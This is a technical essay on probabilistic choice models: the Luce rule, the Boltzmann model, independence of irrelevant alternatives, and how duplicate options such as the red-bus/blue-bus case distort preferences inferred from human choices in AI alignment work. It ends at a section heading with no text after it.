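# Duplicate options and the independence of irrelevant alternatives in models of human choice

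## Choice probabilities, the Luce rule and the Boltzmann model

A probabilistic model of choice predicts how likely a person is to choose each available option. Psychologists built the first such models to study judgments, such as which of two tones sounds louder. Economists later used them to forecast demand, such as how many commuters will drive and how many will take the bus. Researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence mostly use the models in reverse, to estimate what a person wants from what the person does.

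The models in this section predict probabilities, rather than that people always take their top-ranked option, for two reasons. First, people don't always repeat their choices. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) cites a 1997 experiment in which 11 of 12 subjects did not make the same choice when shown the same options again, which no fixed ranking can produce. The paper treats this randomness as part of how people with limited attention and cognitive ability choose, not as measurement error. Second, tastes vary across a population. The economist Daniel McFadden explained in ACCESS Magazine that, because of this variation, some people switch when the cost of an option changes and others don't. An observer who can't see individual tastes can only predict probabilities. A figure such as "73 per cent car" can therefore describe either one commuter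 over a hundred mornings or a hundred commuters on one morning.

A menu is the set of options available when someone makes a choice. A choice rule is a function that gives, for every menu, the probability of choosing each option on it. The probabilities on each menu add up to 1. Ten options can form 1,013 different menus of two or more, and a choice rule may assign each menu its own probabilities, unrelated to those on the others. To predict anything about a menu that nobody has observed yet, we need a rule with more structure.

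### The Luce rule

The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the most widely used structure in 1959. Under the Luce rule each option x has a fixed positive value v(x), and the probability of choosing x from a menu M is its share of the total value on the menu:

P(x from M) = v(x) / (sum of v(y) over every option y in M)

If the car has value 3 and the bus has value 1, a person offered both takes the car three times in four. Multiplying every value by the same number leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the factor cancels. With ten options, nine free numbers therefore determine the choice probabilities on all 1,013 menus of two or more options. So few numbers are enough because v(x) is the same on every menu. Other options affect the probability of x only through the denominator, so the ratio between the probabilities of car and bus is the same whatever else is on offer.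 This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Values must be positive, but it is often more natural to describe how much someone wants a thing with a number that can also be zero or negative. Call that number the reward, R(x), and set v(x) = exp(β·R(x)). The result is the Boltzmann model, named after the physicist whose formula for the energies of particles has the same shape:

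P(x from M) = exp(β·R(x)) / (sum of exp(β·R(y)) over every option y in M)

Every Luce rule can be written as a Boltzmann model, since any positive value is the exponential of some number. The Boltzmann form adds β, the rationality parameter, which sets how closely choices follow rewards. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the Boltzmann model as the most common model of noisy choice in machine learning and in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act according to human values.

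Suppose a commuter can take a car with reward 1 or a bus with reward 0, and β is 1. The car's term is exp(1), about 2.72, and the bus's term is exp(0), which is 1, so the probability of choosing the car is 2.72/3.72, or 0.73. This probability rises to 0.95 at β = 3 and approaches 1 as β goes to infinity. As β goes to 0, both terms approach 1 and the probability falls to 0.5. Negative β describes someone who tends to pick the worse option. If we add walking, with reward −1, and keep β at 1, the probabilities become 0.67 for the car, 0.24 for the bus and 0.09 for walking. At any finite β, every option has a probability above zero.

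Only the product of β and R appears in the formula, so a commuter with rewards of 2 and 0 and a β of 1 has the same choice probabilities as a commuter with rewards of 1 and 0 and a β of 2. Reversing the signs of both β and R also leaves the product unchanged, so someone who wants the car and chooses sensibly is indistinguishable by their choices from someone who hates the car and reliably acts against their own wishes. People who use the model get around this by fixing β in advance, or at least assuming that it is positive.

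Why should the exponential be the right function? Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a derivation that starts from satisficing, Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose we know only that a person's average reward falls short of the best available by some amount ε. Many patterns of choice have that shortfall. Among them, pick the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that is as spread out as the shortfall permits and so assumes nothing further about the person. That pattern is the Boltzmann model, and each ε corresponds to exactly one β. For the commuter choosing between car and bus, β = 1 corresponds to a shortfall of 0.27 and β = 0 to a shortfall of 0.5. (With two options the shortfall already fixes the probabilities, and the entropy condition only starts to do work with three.)

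I take this as a reason to use the model when you know very little, which is weaker than a reason to believe that people behave as it predicts.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list systematic ways people depart from the Boltzmann model. People are influenced by how a choice is worded, weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and misjudge very high and very low probabilities. Lowering β adds noise to the predicted choices but doesn't reproduce errors that consistently go in one direction.

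### Random utility

The same formula can also be derived from an older idea about what happens inside the chooser. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that each object produces an impression that varies at random from one occasion to the next, and that people choose the object whose impression is strongest at that moment. This kind of model is now called a random utility model, in which utilities vary at random and the chooser always takes the option with the highest utility.

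Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* sets out the standard version, in which the utility of each option is a systematic part V plus an error term. The errors are independent, so if the car seems unusually attractive one morning, the bus is no more or less likely to seem so. The errors all follow the same extreme value distribution, also called the Gumbel or double exponential distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer right tail.

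The formula then follows from two facts about Gumbel errors:

- When two options compete, the difference between their errors has a logistic distribution, and the probability that x beats y works out at exp(β·V(x)) / (exp(β·V(x)) + exp(β·V(y))). Here β measures how narrow the errors are: their standard deviation is about 1.28/β.
- The highest of several independent Gumbel utilities is itself a Gumbel utility, with a systematic part equal to the logarithm of the sum of the exp(β·V) terms, divided by β.

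We can find the chance that the car wins on a larger menu by replacing its rivals with the single best rival and applying the two-option formula. With β = 1, the bus at 0 and walking at −1 together act like one rival at 0.31. The car, at 1, beats that rival with probability 0.67, the same figure the Boltzmann model gave above. On this reading, the sum in the denominator summarizes how good the best of the other options is likely to be.

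Econometricians call the result multinomial logit. McFadden (1972), in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, used the related name conditional logit.

The choice of error distribution hardly matters for choices between two options. Thurstone used the normal distribution, though he said that others might do better, and for pairs his model and the Luce rule make almost identical predictions. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, showed that some distributions other than the Gumbel even match the Luce rule exactly for pairs. Once the experiment includes menus of three, only the Gumbel distribution matches it, provided the errors are independent and identically distributed. So a model that fits many pairwise choices very well may still be wrong about larger menus, and pairwise data can't reveal the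 mistake. The data that would reveal it are hard to collect. As Alós-Ferrer and Mihm note in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (2024), Luce's original test of his rule requires choices from every possible menu, which most experiments and surveys cannot obtain.

### Inferring rewards from choices

So far the rewards were known and the choices were the thing to predict. Reward inference turns this around: it means estimating what a person values from the choices they make. The tool is Bayes' rule. An observer starts with several candidate reward functions and a prior probability for each, sees the person choose x from menu M, and multiplies each prior by the probability that a person with those rewards would have chosen x:

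P(R given x) is proportional to P(x from M, given R) × P(R)

The updated beliefs are the products rescaled to add up to 1. The choice model supplies the middle term, so any flaw in the choice model carries over to the conclusions about what the person wants.

The denominator does a surprising amount of the work here. Imagine a commuter who is either hurried or thrifty, and an observer who thinks the two equally likely. If hurried, the commuter's rewards are 2 for the car, 1 for the bus and 0 for walking. If thrifty, they are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the observer sees the commuter take the bus. The bus has reward 1 under both hypotheses, so the numerator is the same for both and everything hangs on what else was available:

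| Menu | P(bus) if hurried | P(bus) if thrifty | Updated probability of thrifty |
|---|---|---|---|
| bus, car | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| bus, walking | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| bus, car, walking | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The same bus ride is evidence of thrift, of hurry, or of neither, depending on the menu. An observer who is wrong about the menu will therefore misjudge the person. For example, if the commuter lives too far out to walk but the observer includes walking as an option, the estimate stays at 0.50 after the ride when it should rise to 0.73.

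β matters as well, because it sets how much each choice counts. At β = 0 choices are random and the observer learns nothing from them. At very high β a single choice works as a hard constraint, ruling out every reward function under which some other option on the menu would have been better.

### Demonstrations, corrections and comparisons as choices

Jeon and colleagues argue that a robot can treat most of what people do around it as a choice from a menu, even though much of it doesn't look like one. Their formalism, reward-rational choice, requires the menu the person was choosing from, which may be implicit, and a way of matching each option on it to something the robot could do. The matching is necessary because nobody can directly compute the reward of a push or a sentence. The reward function applies only to trajectories, which are whole courses of motion, each treated as one option.

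| What the person does | Menu | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two trajectories | The two trajectories shown | Itself |
| Demonstrates a task | Every trajectory the person could have demonstrated | Itself |
| Corrects a robot by pushing its arm | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned trajectory, smoothly bent to pass through the new position |
| Switches the robot off | Switching off, or doing nothing | Stopping where it is, or carrying on as planned |

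Spoken instructions can also be modeled as choices, and their meaning depends partly on the options the speaker didn't choose. A robot told not to go into the water could obey by never moving. But a person who wanted it to stay still would have said so, and a robot that considers the other instructions the person could have given can infer that they want something else.

Jeon and colleagues also compared demonstrations with comparisons in simulated navigation tasks on a 25-by-25 grid. Demonstrations narrowed down the possible rewards faster at first, but comparisons were better for fine-tuning the estimate later. The early advantage makes sense because a demonstration selects one trajectory from all the possible ones, while a comparison selects one from two. These tests treated each answer as a hard constraint, though, so they provide little evidence about people who make mistakes.

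Comparisons have the simplest denominator, with only two terms in it. The Boltzmann model for two options is called the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Dividing through by the numerator gives

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(R(x) − R(y))))

so that only the difference between the two rewards counts. The observer put both options in front of the person and therefore knows the menu exactly.

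For demonstrations, by contrast, the denominator is a sum over every trajectory the person could have produced. There are usually far too many to add up, so researchers approximate the sum, for example by sampling. The robot isn't given a list of these trajectories, and Jeon and colleagues call such implicit menus risky because the robot's designer may get the menu wrong and infer worse rewards as a result. Any list the designer writes down or samples will include many trajectories that differ by only a centimetre in places, and each adds its own full term to the sum.

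## What independence of irrelevant alternatives requires

Nothing in the Boltzmann formula measures how alike two options are, and Luce built this feature in from the start. Train (2012), in *Logit*, credits him with deriving the formula from independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Stated exactly, IIA requires that for any options x and y and any menus M and N that contain them,

P(x from M) / P(y from M) = P(x from N) / P(y from N)

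Luce's own version, the Choice Axiom, concerns a menu M and a smaller menu S inside it. For any option x in S, the probability of choosing x from M must equal the probability that the choice from M falls in S, multiplied by the probability of choosing x from S alone. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* that the two versions are equivalent.

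### From the condition to the Luce rule

When every choice probability is positive, IIA and the Luce rule are equivalent. The Luce rule implies IIA because the denominators cancel in the ratio of two options' probabilities. For the other direction, suppose v(x) is the probability of choosing x from the menu that contains every option. IIA requires the probabilities on any smaller menu to have the same ratios as these values. Since those probabilities must also add up to 1, the probability of choosing x from the smaller menu must be v(x) divided by the sum of the values on that menu.

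Suppose a commuter takes the car with probability 0.6, the bus with 0.3 and a bicycle with 0.1. If the car is unavailable, the ratio of bus to bicycle must stay three to one, so their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25.

The proof needs positive probabilities because a ratio of zero to zero is undefined. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues showed that, without that assumption, the Choice Axiom implies that a person first keeps only the available options that rank highest in some fixed ranking, and then chooses among them by the Luce rule. A commuter who never cycles when a car or a bus is available can therefore satisfy the axiom.

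The proof also needs data from every menu, because with fewer menus IIA can hold even when the Luce rule fails. Suppose we observe only menus of two options, and the commuter prefers car to bus by two to one, bus to bicycle by two to one, and bicycle to car by two to one. No pair of options appears on more than one menu, so IIA holds trivially. Yet no three values can produce these odds, because the odds multiply to 8 and the Luce rule requires them to multiply to 1.

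Rodrigues-Neto, Ryan and Taylor (2025), in *Cycle conditions for "Luce rationality"*, discuss the stronger condition that works for any collection of menus, which requires the odds to multiply to 1 around every such circle, including circles that pass through larger menus. They also show that plain IIA is enough if every menu with more than one option includes the same default, such as staying at home, because each option's value can then be calculated from its odds against the default.

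### Conditions with similar names

The statistician Herman Chernoff and the economist Amartya Sen both studied a condition closely related to IIA that applies to non-random choice. If someone chooses x from a menu, they should still choose x from any smaller version of that menu that contains it. The web article *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* illustrates a violation with a joke in which Groucho Marx orders steak at a restaurant that also offers fish and chicken. The waiter comes back to say that the fish has run out, and Groucho says that in that case he'll have the chicken.

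Luce called his Choice Axiom "a natural probabilistic formulation" of a principle due to the economist Kenneth Arrow, and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues identify that principle with a version of the smaller-menu condition. They show that the Choice Axiom implies this condition for the set of options that a person has any chance of choosing. If every option on every menu has a positive probability, that set is the whole menu and the condition holds automatically, but IIA still restricts the odds.

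Arrow is better known for another condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which applies to group decisions. A voting method satisfies it if the group's ranking of A against B depends only on how each member ranks A against B. In this condition, the menu stays fixed while opinions about a third option change.

One voting method gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third. If three voters rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A, B beats A by 7 points to 6. If the last two voters then decide that C is worse than A and rank B over A over C, A wins by 8 points to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The method therefore violates Arrow's condition, but the example doesn't show whether any of the voters satisfies Luce's.

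Regularity requires that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing another one. It fails if a city opens a tram line and the share of commuters who drive rises from 50 to 55 per cent with nothing else changed. A random utility model can't produce this rise if the new option does not change the distribution of the other utilities, because whenever the car has the highest utility on the larger menu, it also has the highest on the smaller one. The Luce rule also satisfies regularity, since a new option only increases the denominator.

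Regularity does not imply IIA, so it is the weaker requirement. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) gives a counterexample using Thompson sampling, a method a learning program uses to choose which action to try. The program holds a range of plausible values for each action, draws one value at random for each, and takes the action with the highest draw. In the example, action a is worth 2 or 5 with equal probability, action b is independently worth 0 or 4 with equal probability, and action c is certainly worth 3.

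| Draw for a | Draw for b | Choice from a and b | Choice from a, b and c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | a | c |
| 2 | 4 | b | b |
| 5 | 0 | a | a |
| 5 | 4 | a | a |

With only a and b available, a wins three times as often as b. Adding c lowers that ratio to 2, which violates IIA. Regularity holds, because a's probability falls from 0.75 to 0.5 and b's stays at 0.25. Action c wins a case that a used to win with a low draw, but it takes none from b, because b never wins with a draw below 3. None of these actions is a copy of another, so IIA can fail without duplicates.

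### Why the function is exponential

IIA by itself doesn't explain why probabilities should depend on the exponential of reward. Someone who chose in proportion to reward itself, with rewards all positive, would also satisfy it. That person would choose an option with reward 2 twice as often as one with reward 1, but an option with reward 12 only 1.09 times as often as one with reward 11. To get the exponential we have to assume that only the difference between two rewards matters:

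P(x from M) / P(y from M) = ψ(R(x) − R(y))

Here ψ is the same increasing function for every pair of options on every menu. The assumption is natural if reward has no meaningful zero point, because adding 10 to every reward should then change nothing.

Now put three options x, y and z on one menu. The ratio of x to z equals the ratio of x to y times the ratio of y to z. Writing a for the reward difference between x and y, and b for the difference between y and z, we get

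ψ(a) · ψ(b) = ψ(a + b)

Suppose ψ(1) is 3, so that one unit of extra reward triples an option's odds. Then ψ(2) must be 9 and ψ(3) must be 27. ψ(½) must be the square root of 3, since two half-unit increases must together triple the odds. The same reasoning determines ψ at every fraction, and because ψ is increasing, those values determine it everywhere else. So ψ(d) = 3^d = exp(βd), where β = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Pitis traces this argument to Luce, who credited the technical proof to Ernest Adams and Samuel Messick.

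With only two options, the only remaining constraint is that swapping x and y must invert the ratio, so ψ(a) · ψ(−a) = 1, which many functions satisfy. One example is Thurstone's model with normal errors, scaled so that a reward difference of 1 gives a probability of 0.84, or odds of 5.3 to 1. A difference of 2 then gives a probability of 0.977, or odds of 43 to 1, whereas the exponential would require 5.3 squared, or 28 to 1. Thurstone's odds are possible as long as people only compare pairs, but not on a menu of three, where the odds between neighbours have to multiply.

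### What Yellott proved about the errors

Yellott proved that if the errors are independent and identically distributed, only Gumbel errors give the Luce rule once menus of three are included. The independence has to be assumed, because adding the same random amount to every utility changes no choices, so we can't tell from choices alone whether the utilities share such a component.

Yellott also found that a weaker requirement, about duplicate options, leads to the same result. A person chooses one drink from a menu of coffee, tea and milk. If the menu instead has k identical copies of each drink, and the person still takes only one, it seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should be the same for every k. Among models with independent, identically distributed errors, only those with Gumbel errors have this property for menus of any size, and those are the ones that satisfy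 IIA.

This is because the highest of k Gumbel draws follows the same distribution as a single draw, shifted up by an amount that depends only on k. The shift is the same for all three drinks, so the comparison between them doesn't change. If the errors instead have a fixed upper limit, the largest error for each drink approaches that limit as k grows, and the drink with the highest fixed part eventually wins almost every time.

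As an argument for IIA, this depends on giving each of the identical cups its own independent error. If a person's momentary liking for coffee applied to every cup of it, extra cups would make no difference under any error distribution, and the requirement would no longer single out the Gumbel. Independent errors also mean that duplicating only one drink changes the choice probabilities. If the three drinks have equal values, doubling only the coffee raises its total probability from one third to one half.

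Suppose people name the option with the highest utility as their favourite and the one with the lowest as their least favourite, and the chance of naming x the better of two options always equals the chance of naming the other the worse. Luce proved in 1959 that the Luce rule then can't hold for both tasks unless every option is equally likely to be chosen. Yellott explained that Gumbel errors have a long right tail, and picking the lowest utility amounts to flipping them so that the tail is on the left, which means they are no longer Gumbel.

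### What the condition buys and what it costs

IIA makes data collection much cheaper. Suppose a survey records people's choices among hundreds of flats, and the analyst wants to work with only twenty. Under the Choice Axiom, the people who chose one of those twenty chose as if the other flats had not been available. The analyst can discard everyone else's choices and still estimate the relative values of the twenty flats correctly.

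Adding a new option also takes little work, because the analyst has to estimate only that option's value, for example by comparing it with one existing option, and can leave all the old values unchanged. Pitis sees the same advantage for artificial agents whose set of possible actions keeps changing.

In principle, nine pairwise comparisons that link ten options in a chain determine all ten values up to a common scale, and so predict the choices from every menu. But these nine comparisons can never contradict the Luce rule, whatever people choose, because the chain has no loop. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* discusses this tension between estimating values and testing the model. Comparing all 45 pairs would give 36 independent checks, by the count in Rodrigues-Neto and colleagues. A more common test, due to Jerry Hausman and McFadden, fits the model once to the full menu and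 once to part of it. If IIA holds, the two sets of estimates should differ only by chance.

A drawback of independence of irrelevant alternatives is that it requires a new option to take the same fraction of choices from every existing one, which economists call proportional substitution. Suppose that out of 100 households buying a car, 60 choose a large petrol car and 40 a small petrol car. A small electric car then goes on sale, and 20 of the 100 choose it instead. To keep the ratio of large to small petrol cars at 60 to 40, the remaining 80 households must split 48 to 32. A model with this property therefore predicts that 12 of the electric car's buyers would otherwise have bought the large car and 8 the small one.

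Most people would expect a small electric car to compete mainly with small petrol cars. If 18 of its 20 buyers would otherwise have bought a small petrol car, the model overstates the number of large cars leaving the road by a factor of six. Better estimates of the three values won't fix this, because any values that give the electric car 20 per cent of the new market and the petrol cars a ratio of 60 to 40 in the old one produce the same split. The error is most obvious when the new option is an exact copy of an existing one, the case Gerard Debreu raised against Luce in 1960.

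### Should an artificial agent satisfy IIA?

Experiments can test whether people obey IIA. Pitis asks instead whether it is a good principle for designing an agent in reinforcement learning, where a program learns which actions earn the most reward. Designers often use the Boltzmann model to make such an agent choose. Standard expected utility theory values a random choice at the average of its outcomes, but the formula often paired with the Boltzmann model adds a bonus for the entropy of the agent's choices. This bonus is larger when the choices are more spread out.

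Pitis defends the bonus by separating chance from choice. When the environment picks an outcome at random, averaging is right. When the agent itself picks, he argues, having the options can be worth more than a lottery over the same outcomes, because the agent keeps the ability to change its behaviour. He then imposes two forms of IIA, together with the requirements that better actions get higher probabilities and that improving an action never makes a menu worth less:

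- Policy IIA: the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference between their values. This is the assumption that produced the exponential above.
- Value IIA: the probability of an action depends only on how much value the menu would lose if that action disappeared, whatever else is on the menu.

With at least three actions, his theorem gives the Boltzmann model and fixes the value of a menu as 1/β times the logarithm of the sum of the exp(β·R) terms. This equals the average reward plus the entropy divided by β. For the earlier commuter with rewards of 1 for the car, 0 for the bus and −1 for walking, and β = 1, the average reward is 0.58 and the entropy is 0.83, so the menu is worth 1.41. Without the car it would be worth 0.31. This loss of 1.09 is enough to calculate the car's probability, which is 1 − exp(−1.09), or about 0.67. Applying the same valuation to a sequence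 of decisions gives the soft Bellman equation, which many learning algorithms already use to calculate long-run value.

Value IIA is a strong assumption, and Pitis acknowledges that much of his result depends on it. Policy IIA and the preference for better actions already give the Boltzmann probabilities, by the classical argument. Value IIA adds the entropy bonus and rules out plain averaging. If all the actions on a menu are equally good, removing one leaves the average unchanged, so the loss is zero. But each action's probability is one half on a menu of two and one tenth on a menu of ten, so the probability can't be a function of the loss, as Value IIA requires. Pitis also acknowledges that his axioms don't explain why having a choice is valuable in the first place.

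Duplicates make the assumption look worse. By his formula, a menu of n equally good actions is worth their common reward plus log(n)/β. With β = 1, an agent facing ten identical doors would value its position 2.3 units above that of an agent facing one of them, although the extra doors lead nowhere new. Pitis recommends against the Boltzmann model when actions are similar, as when a language model chooses among eleven responses, ten of them paraphrases of one another. For other settings, he suggests picking two actions, adding or removing others, and checking whether the ratio of the two actions' choice probabilities stays the same.

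## The red-bus/blue-bus objection and its effect on inferred preferences

The economist Gerard Debreu reviewed Luce's book for the *American Economic Review* in 1960 and objected to the choice rule with an example about music. Blavatskyy (2024), in *Debreu's choice model*, lists the three options: a Debussy quartet, Beethoven's Eighth Symphony, and the same symphony under a different conductor. Suppose a listener picks the Debussy over either Beethoven three times in five and has no preference between the conductors. The Luce rule then assigns a value of 3 to the Debussy and 2 to each Beethoven, so the Debussy's probability is 3/7, or 43 per cent, when all three are available. Under the rule, adding the second conductor therefore changes the listener's most likely choice from Debussy to Beethoven.

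McFadden later popularised a version with buses. A commuter is equally likely to take the car or the red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for the paint. Under the Luce rule all three options have the same value, so the probability of driving falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although neither driving nor bus travel has changed. With n equally good buses it falls to 1/(n + 1), which is about 9 per cent for ten buses and 1 per cent for a hundred. The rule therefore implies that a city could get most drivers off the road by painting every bus a different colour. Most people would intuitively expect the probability of driving to stay at 1/2 however many colours there are.

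Gul and colleagues, who use a train and two buses in their example, note that econometricians call the general difficulty the duplicates problem. The Boltzmann model satisfies Luce's condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Debreu's example is an argument against that condition. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mistakenly credit Debreu with introducing the condition and write that the Boltzmann model violates it.

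### The argument step by step

The objection shows that three claims can't all be true of the same commuter:

1. When the menu is the car and one bus, of either colour, the commuter drives half the time.
2. Adding a bus of the other colour leaves the probability of driving at one half.
3. The odds of the car against each bus are the same on every menu that contains both, as the Luce rule requires.

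When the commuter chooses between the car and either bus alone, the odds are 1 to 1. When both buses are available, the car has a probability of 1/2 and the buses share the other half. At least one bus therefore has a probability of 1/4 or less, so the odds of the car against that bus are at least 2 to 1. This holds however the commuter divides rides between the buses, so the argument doesn't need to assume an even split.

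Gul and colleagues add that no Luce rule comes close to giving the car a half share against both one bus and two. Suppose each bus has a value of 1 and the car has a value of c. A half share against one bus requires c = 1, while a half share against two requires c = 2. The larger of the two errors is smallest at c = √2, which predicts a car share of 59 per cent against one bus and 41 per cent against two. Both predictions are wrong by almost nine percentage points. If the larger menu has ten buses, even the best value of c gives errors of 26 points.

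The example uses a tie only to keep the numbers simple. If the commuter drives with probability p when there is one bus, the Luce rule lowers this to p/(2 − p) when an identical bus is added. A p of 0.6 falls to 0.43, but a p of 0.99 falls only to 0.98, so the objection matters most for choices that were already close. In the Boltzmann model, a high enough β makes the effect of any given number of copies negligible if the car is even slightly better than the bus, but no value of β removes the effect when the two are exactly tied.

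Replacing the Luce rule with a similar formula doesn't help either. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, considered all rules that give each option one average score and calculate probabilities from the differences between scores, with a higher score always raising an option's probability. In his example, the options are a pony and two bicycles that differ in colour. When offered two options at a time, people are as likely to choose the pony as either bicycle, and they regard the bicycles as equivalent. All three options must therefore have equal scores, so each gets a third of the choices from the full menu. McFadden's intuition, like Debreu's, is that the pony should get half and each bicycle a quarter. Thurstone's model with independent normal errors fails in the same way. To get the right answer, a rule must account for how much the options resemble each other as well as how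 good each one is.

Blavatskyy's model illustrates what happens without information about which options are duplicates. It keeps Luce's formula for pairs and changes it for larger menus to give the intuitive answer in Debreu's example. Suppose the car is worth 1 and each of two buses is worth 2. By the formulas in Blavatskyy's appendix, the car's probability is 1/3, the same as against a single bus, whereas the Luce rule makes it 1/5. But only the values enter the formulas, so replacing the blue bus with a train worth 2 would leave the car's probability at 1/3, even though some drivers who would turn down a bus might take a train.

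### When a copy does cost the car something

Whether adding a duplicate bus changes the probability of choosing the car depends on why choices are random. Suppose half the people in a town always prefer driving and the other half always prefer the bus. Adding a blue bus gives the drivers no reason to switch, so half the town still drives. Now suppose a single commuter has no preference and picks uniformly at random from a list of ways to get to work. Adding a second bus to the list lowers the car's probability from 1/2 to 1/3, as the Luce rule predicts.

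Sawtooth Software's *The Red-Bus/Blue-Bus Problem*, a manual page for market researchers, repeats the usual objection that independence of irrelevant alternatives predicts a blue bus will raise the buses' combined share from 50 to 67 per cent, when it should stay near 50. But the page also accepts that some of this increase is realistic. Buyers don't always think the best possible decision is worth the time, particularly for minor purchases, so a duplicate product may win more sales than a model of careful buyers would predict.

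A second bus can also shorten the wait. If each line runs every twenty minutes and the two timetables are evenly staggered, the average wait for someone who turns up at random falls from ten minutes to five, so more people should take the bus. But the Luce rule determines how many more without any information about the timetable. In a Boltzmann model with β = 1, adding an identical bus lowers the car's share as much as raising the reward of the first bus by ln 2, or 0.69. If saving five minutes is worth only 0.2, the buses' combined share should rise from 50 to 55 per cent, rather than to the 67 per cent that the model predicts. If both buses leave at the same moment, it shouldn't rise at all. Careful versions of the example therefore rule out such benefits. The online text *Discussion of modeling assumptions*, for instance, specifies that the two buses have exactly the same service characteristics.

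Gul and colleagues suggest instead that the commuter may care about colour. Someone who loves blue and hates red would not regard the two buses as copies, so we shouldn't expect the car's share to stay the same when a blue bus is first offered. That changes who the example applies to, but the objection still holds if a copy adds nothing for some people and some menus, because the Luce rule requires the copy to take the same fraction of the car's choices in those cases too.

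### Applying the rule only to distinct options

McFadden advised using the model only where people see the options as distinct. If the commuter thinks of the choice as "drive or take a bus", the menu should have two entries, and the Luce rule then gives the car a probability of one half.

A city may have thousands of flats, many of them nearly interchangeable. McFadden's *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* (1978) describes two extremes. At one, people see every dwelling as a separate option, and at the other, they see all dwellings with the same observed features as virtually the same. A model should list individual dwellings for the first group and types of dwelling for the second. Most people are presumably somewhere in between, and McFadden proposed a family of models, including nested logit, that use data to estimate how similar the dwellings seem.

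The simple advice to merge duplicates and list distinct options separately has a serious problem when options are only partly alike. Suppose a city adds a tram that commuters find partly like the bus, and the share who drive falls from 50 to 42 per cent. If the analyst lists the tram separately, with the same value as the car and the bus, the rule predicts that 33 per cent will drive. If the analyst merges the tram with the bus, it predicts 50 per cent. Neither prediction matches the observed share, and the advice offers no other way to list the options.

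It is also unclear how finely to divide options that vary continuously, such as the paths of a robot arm. If paths a millimetre apart count as one option, then so do any two paths linked by a chain of millimetre steps, which makes every path the same option. Any cut-off that prevents this will separate some paths that are almost identical.

A more basic worry is that the advice can make the Luce rule impossible to test. An analyst who merges two options whenever the predictions fail, and separates them whenever that improves the fit, will never find evidence against the rule. To avoid this, the analyst needs to decide which options are distinct without relying on whether the rule holds for them.

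Still, choosing a better menu can help a lot. Cundy and Filan point out that someone crossing a city chooses between walking, taking a taxi and using public transport, rather than among all the physically possible routes. They modelled a person as a Boltzmann chooser whose menu contains a few such high-level plans as well as single steps. They inferred rewards from the behaviour of a simulated taxi driver on a five-by-five grid, without knowing in advance which squares the driver could enter without penalty. Allowing for high-level plans kept the inference accurate where the standard method failed.

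The simulated driver did plan in this way, so the grid test shows only that a model with the right set of options does better than one with a wrong set. The test on people is more informative. In the online game Wikispeedia, players follow links from one Wikipedia article to reach another, and the model with high-level plans predicted players' goals much more accurately than the standard one. It remained more accurate when the observer had only a vague idea of which plans the players had in mind. The model with plans requires more computation, because an observed route could have come from many combinations of plans and steps, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of places a plan might lead to.

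### The rule as an idealization

A defender can also say that the Luce rule was never meant to hold everywhere, and is a useful idealization like the physicist's frictionless plane. McFadden's 1978 paper takes a similar position, describing independence of irrelevant alternatives as extremely useful for simplifying estimation and forecasting, but implausible where the unobserved influences on different options aren't independent. For two buses with the same seats, route and delays, those influences are nearly identical.

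This is a reasonable defence of using the rule for a car, a bicycle and a train. It works less well in general, because the size of the error depends on how many copies are on the menu. With two buses, the rule gives the car a 33 per cent chance of being chosen, when the true figure is 50. With a hundred buses, it gives the car a 1 per cent chance. Someone who treats a plane as frictionless can usually estimate the friction, but someone who fits the Luce rule to choices from one menu may see no sign of the error.

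### How copies create a preference for the car

Suppose 100 commuters choose between a car, a red bus and a blue bus. Fifty drive, 25 take the red bus and 25 take the blue bus. The commuters regard the two buses as interchangeable, so if there were only one bus, 50 would take it. Rodríguez uses a similar case in his lecture notes on logit models, with a train in place of the car.

An observer who fits the Luce rule to these choices concludes that the car is worth twice as much as either bus, since values of 2, 1 and 1 reproduce the shares exactly. In a Boltzmann model with β = 1, the car's inferred reward is 0.69 higher than either bus's. Yet as a group, these commuters are indifferent between driving and taking a bus.

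The mistake becomes visible if the company withdraws the blue bus. With values of 2 for the car and 1 for the red bus, the observer predicts that two-thirds of the commuters will drive, so about 17 of the 25 blue-bus riders should switch to cars and about 8 to the red bus. Instead, all 25 take the red bus. A city that relied on the forecast would plan for 67 cars instead of 50.

The invented preference grows with the number of copies. If the bus riders were spread evenly over n buses, each bus would have 1/n as many riders as there are drivers, and the fitted reward gap would be ln n. With ten buses the gap would be 2.3, and the observer would predict that 91 per cent of commuters would drive if only one bus remained. The true figure would still be 50 per cent.

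More data from the same menu wouldn't help. With a million commuters instead of a hundred, the observer would estimate the three shares more precisely and be more confident of the wrong reward gap. Choices from a second menu, such as the car and one bus, would expose the error. But an observer who sees the 50–50 split on that menu first will correctly conclude that the car and the bus are equally good, and then wrongly predict that only a third of commuters will drive once the blue bus is added.

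### Learning too little from buses and too much from cars

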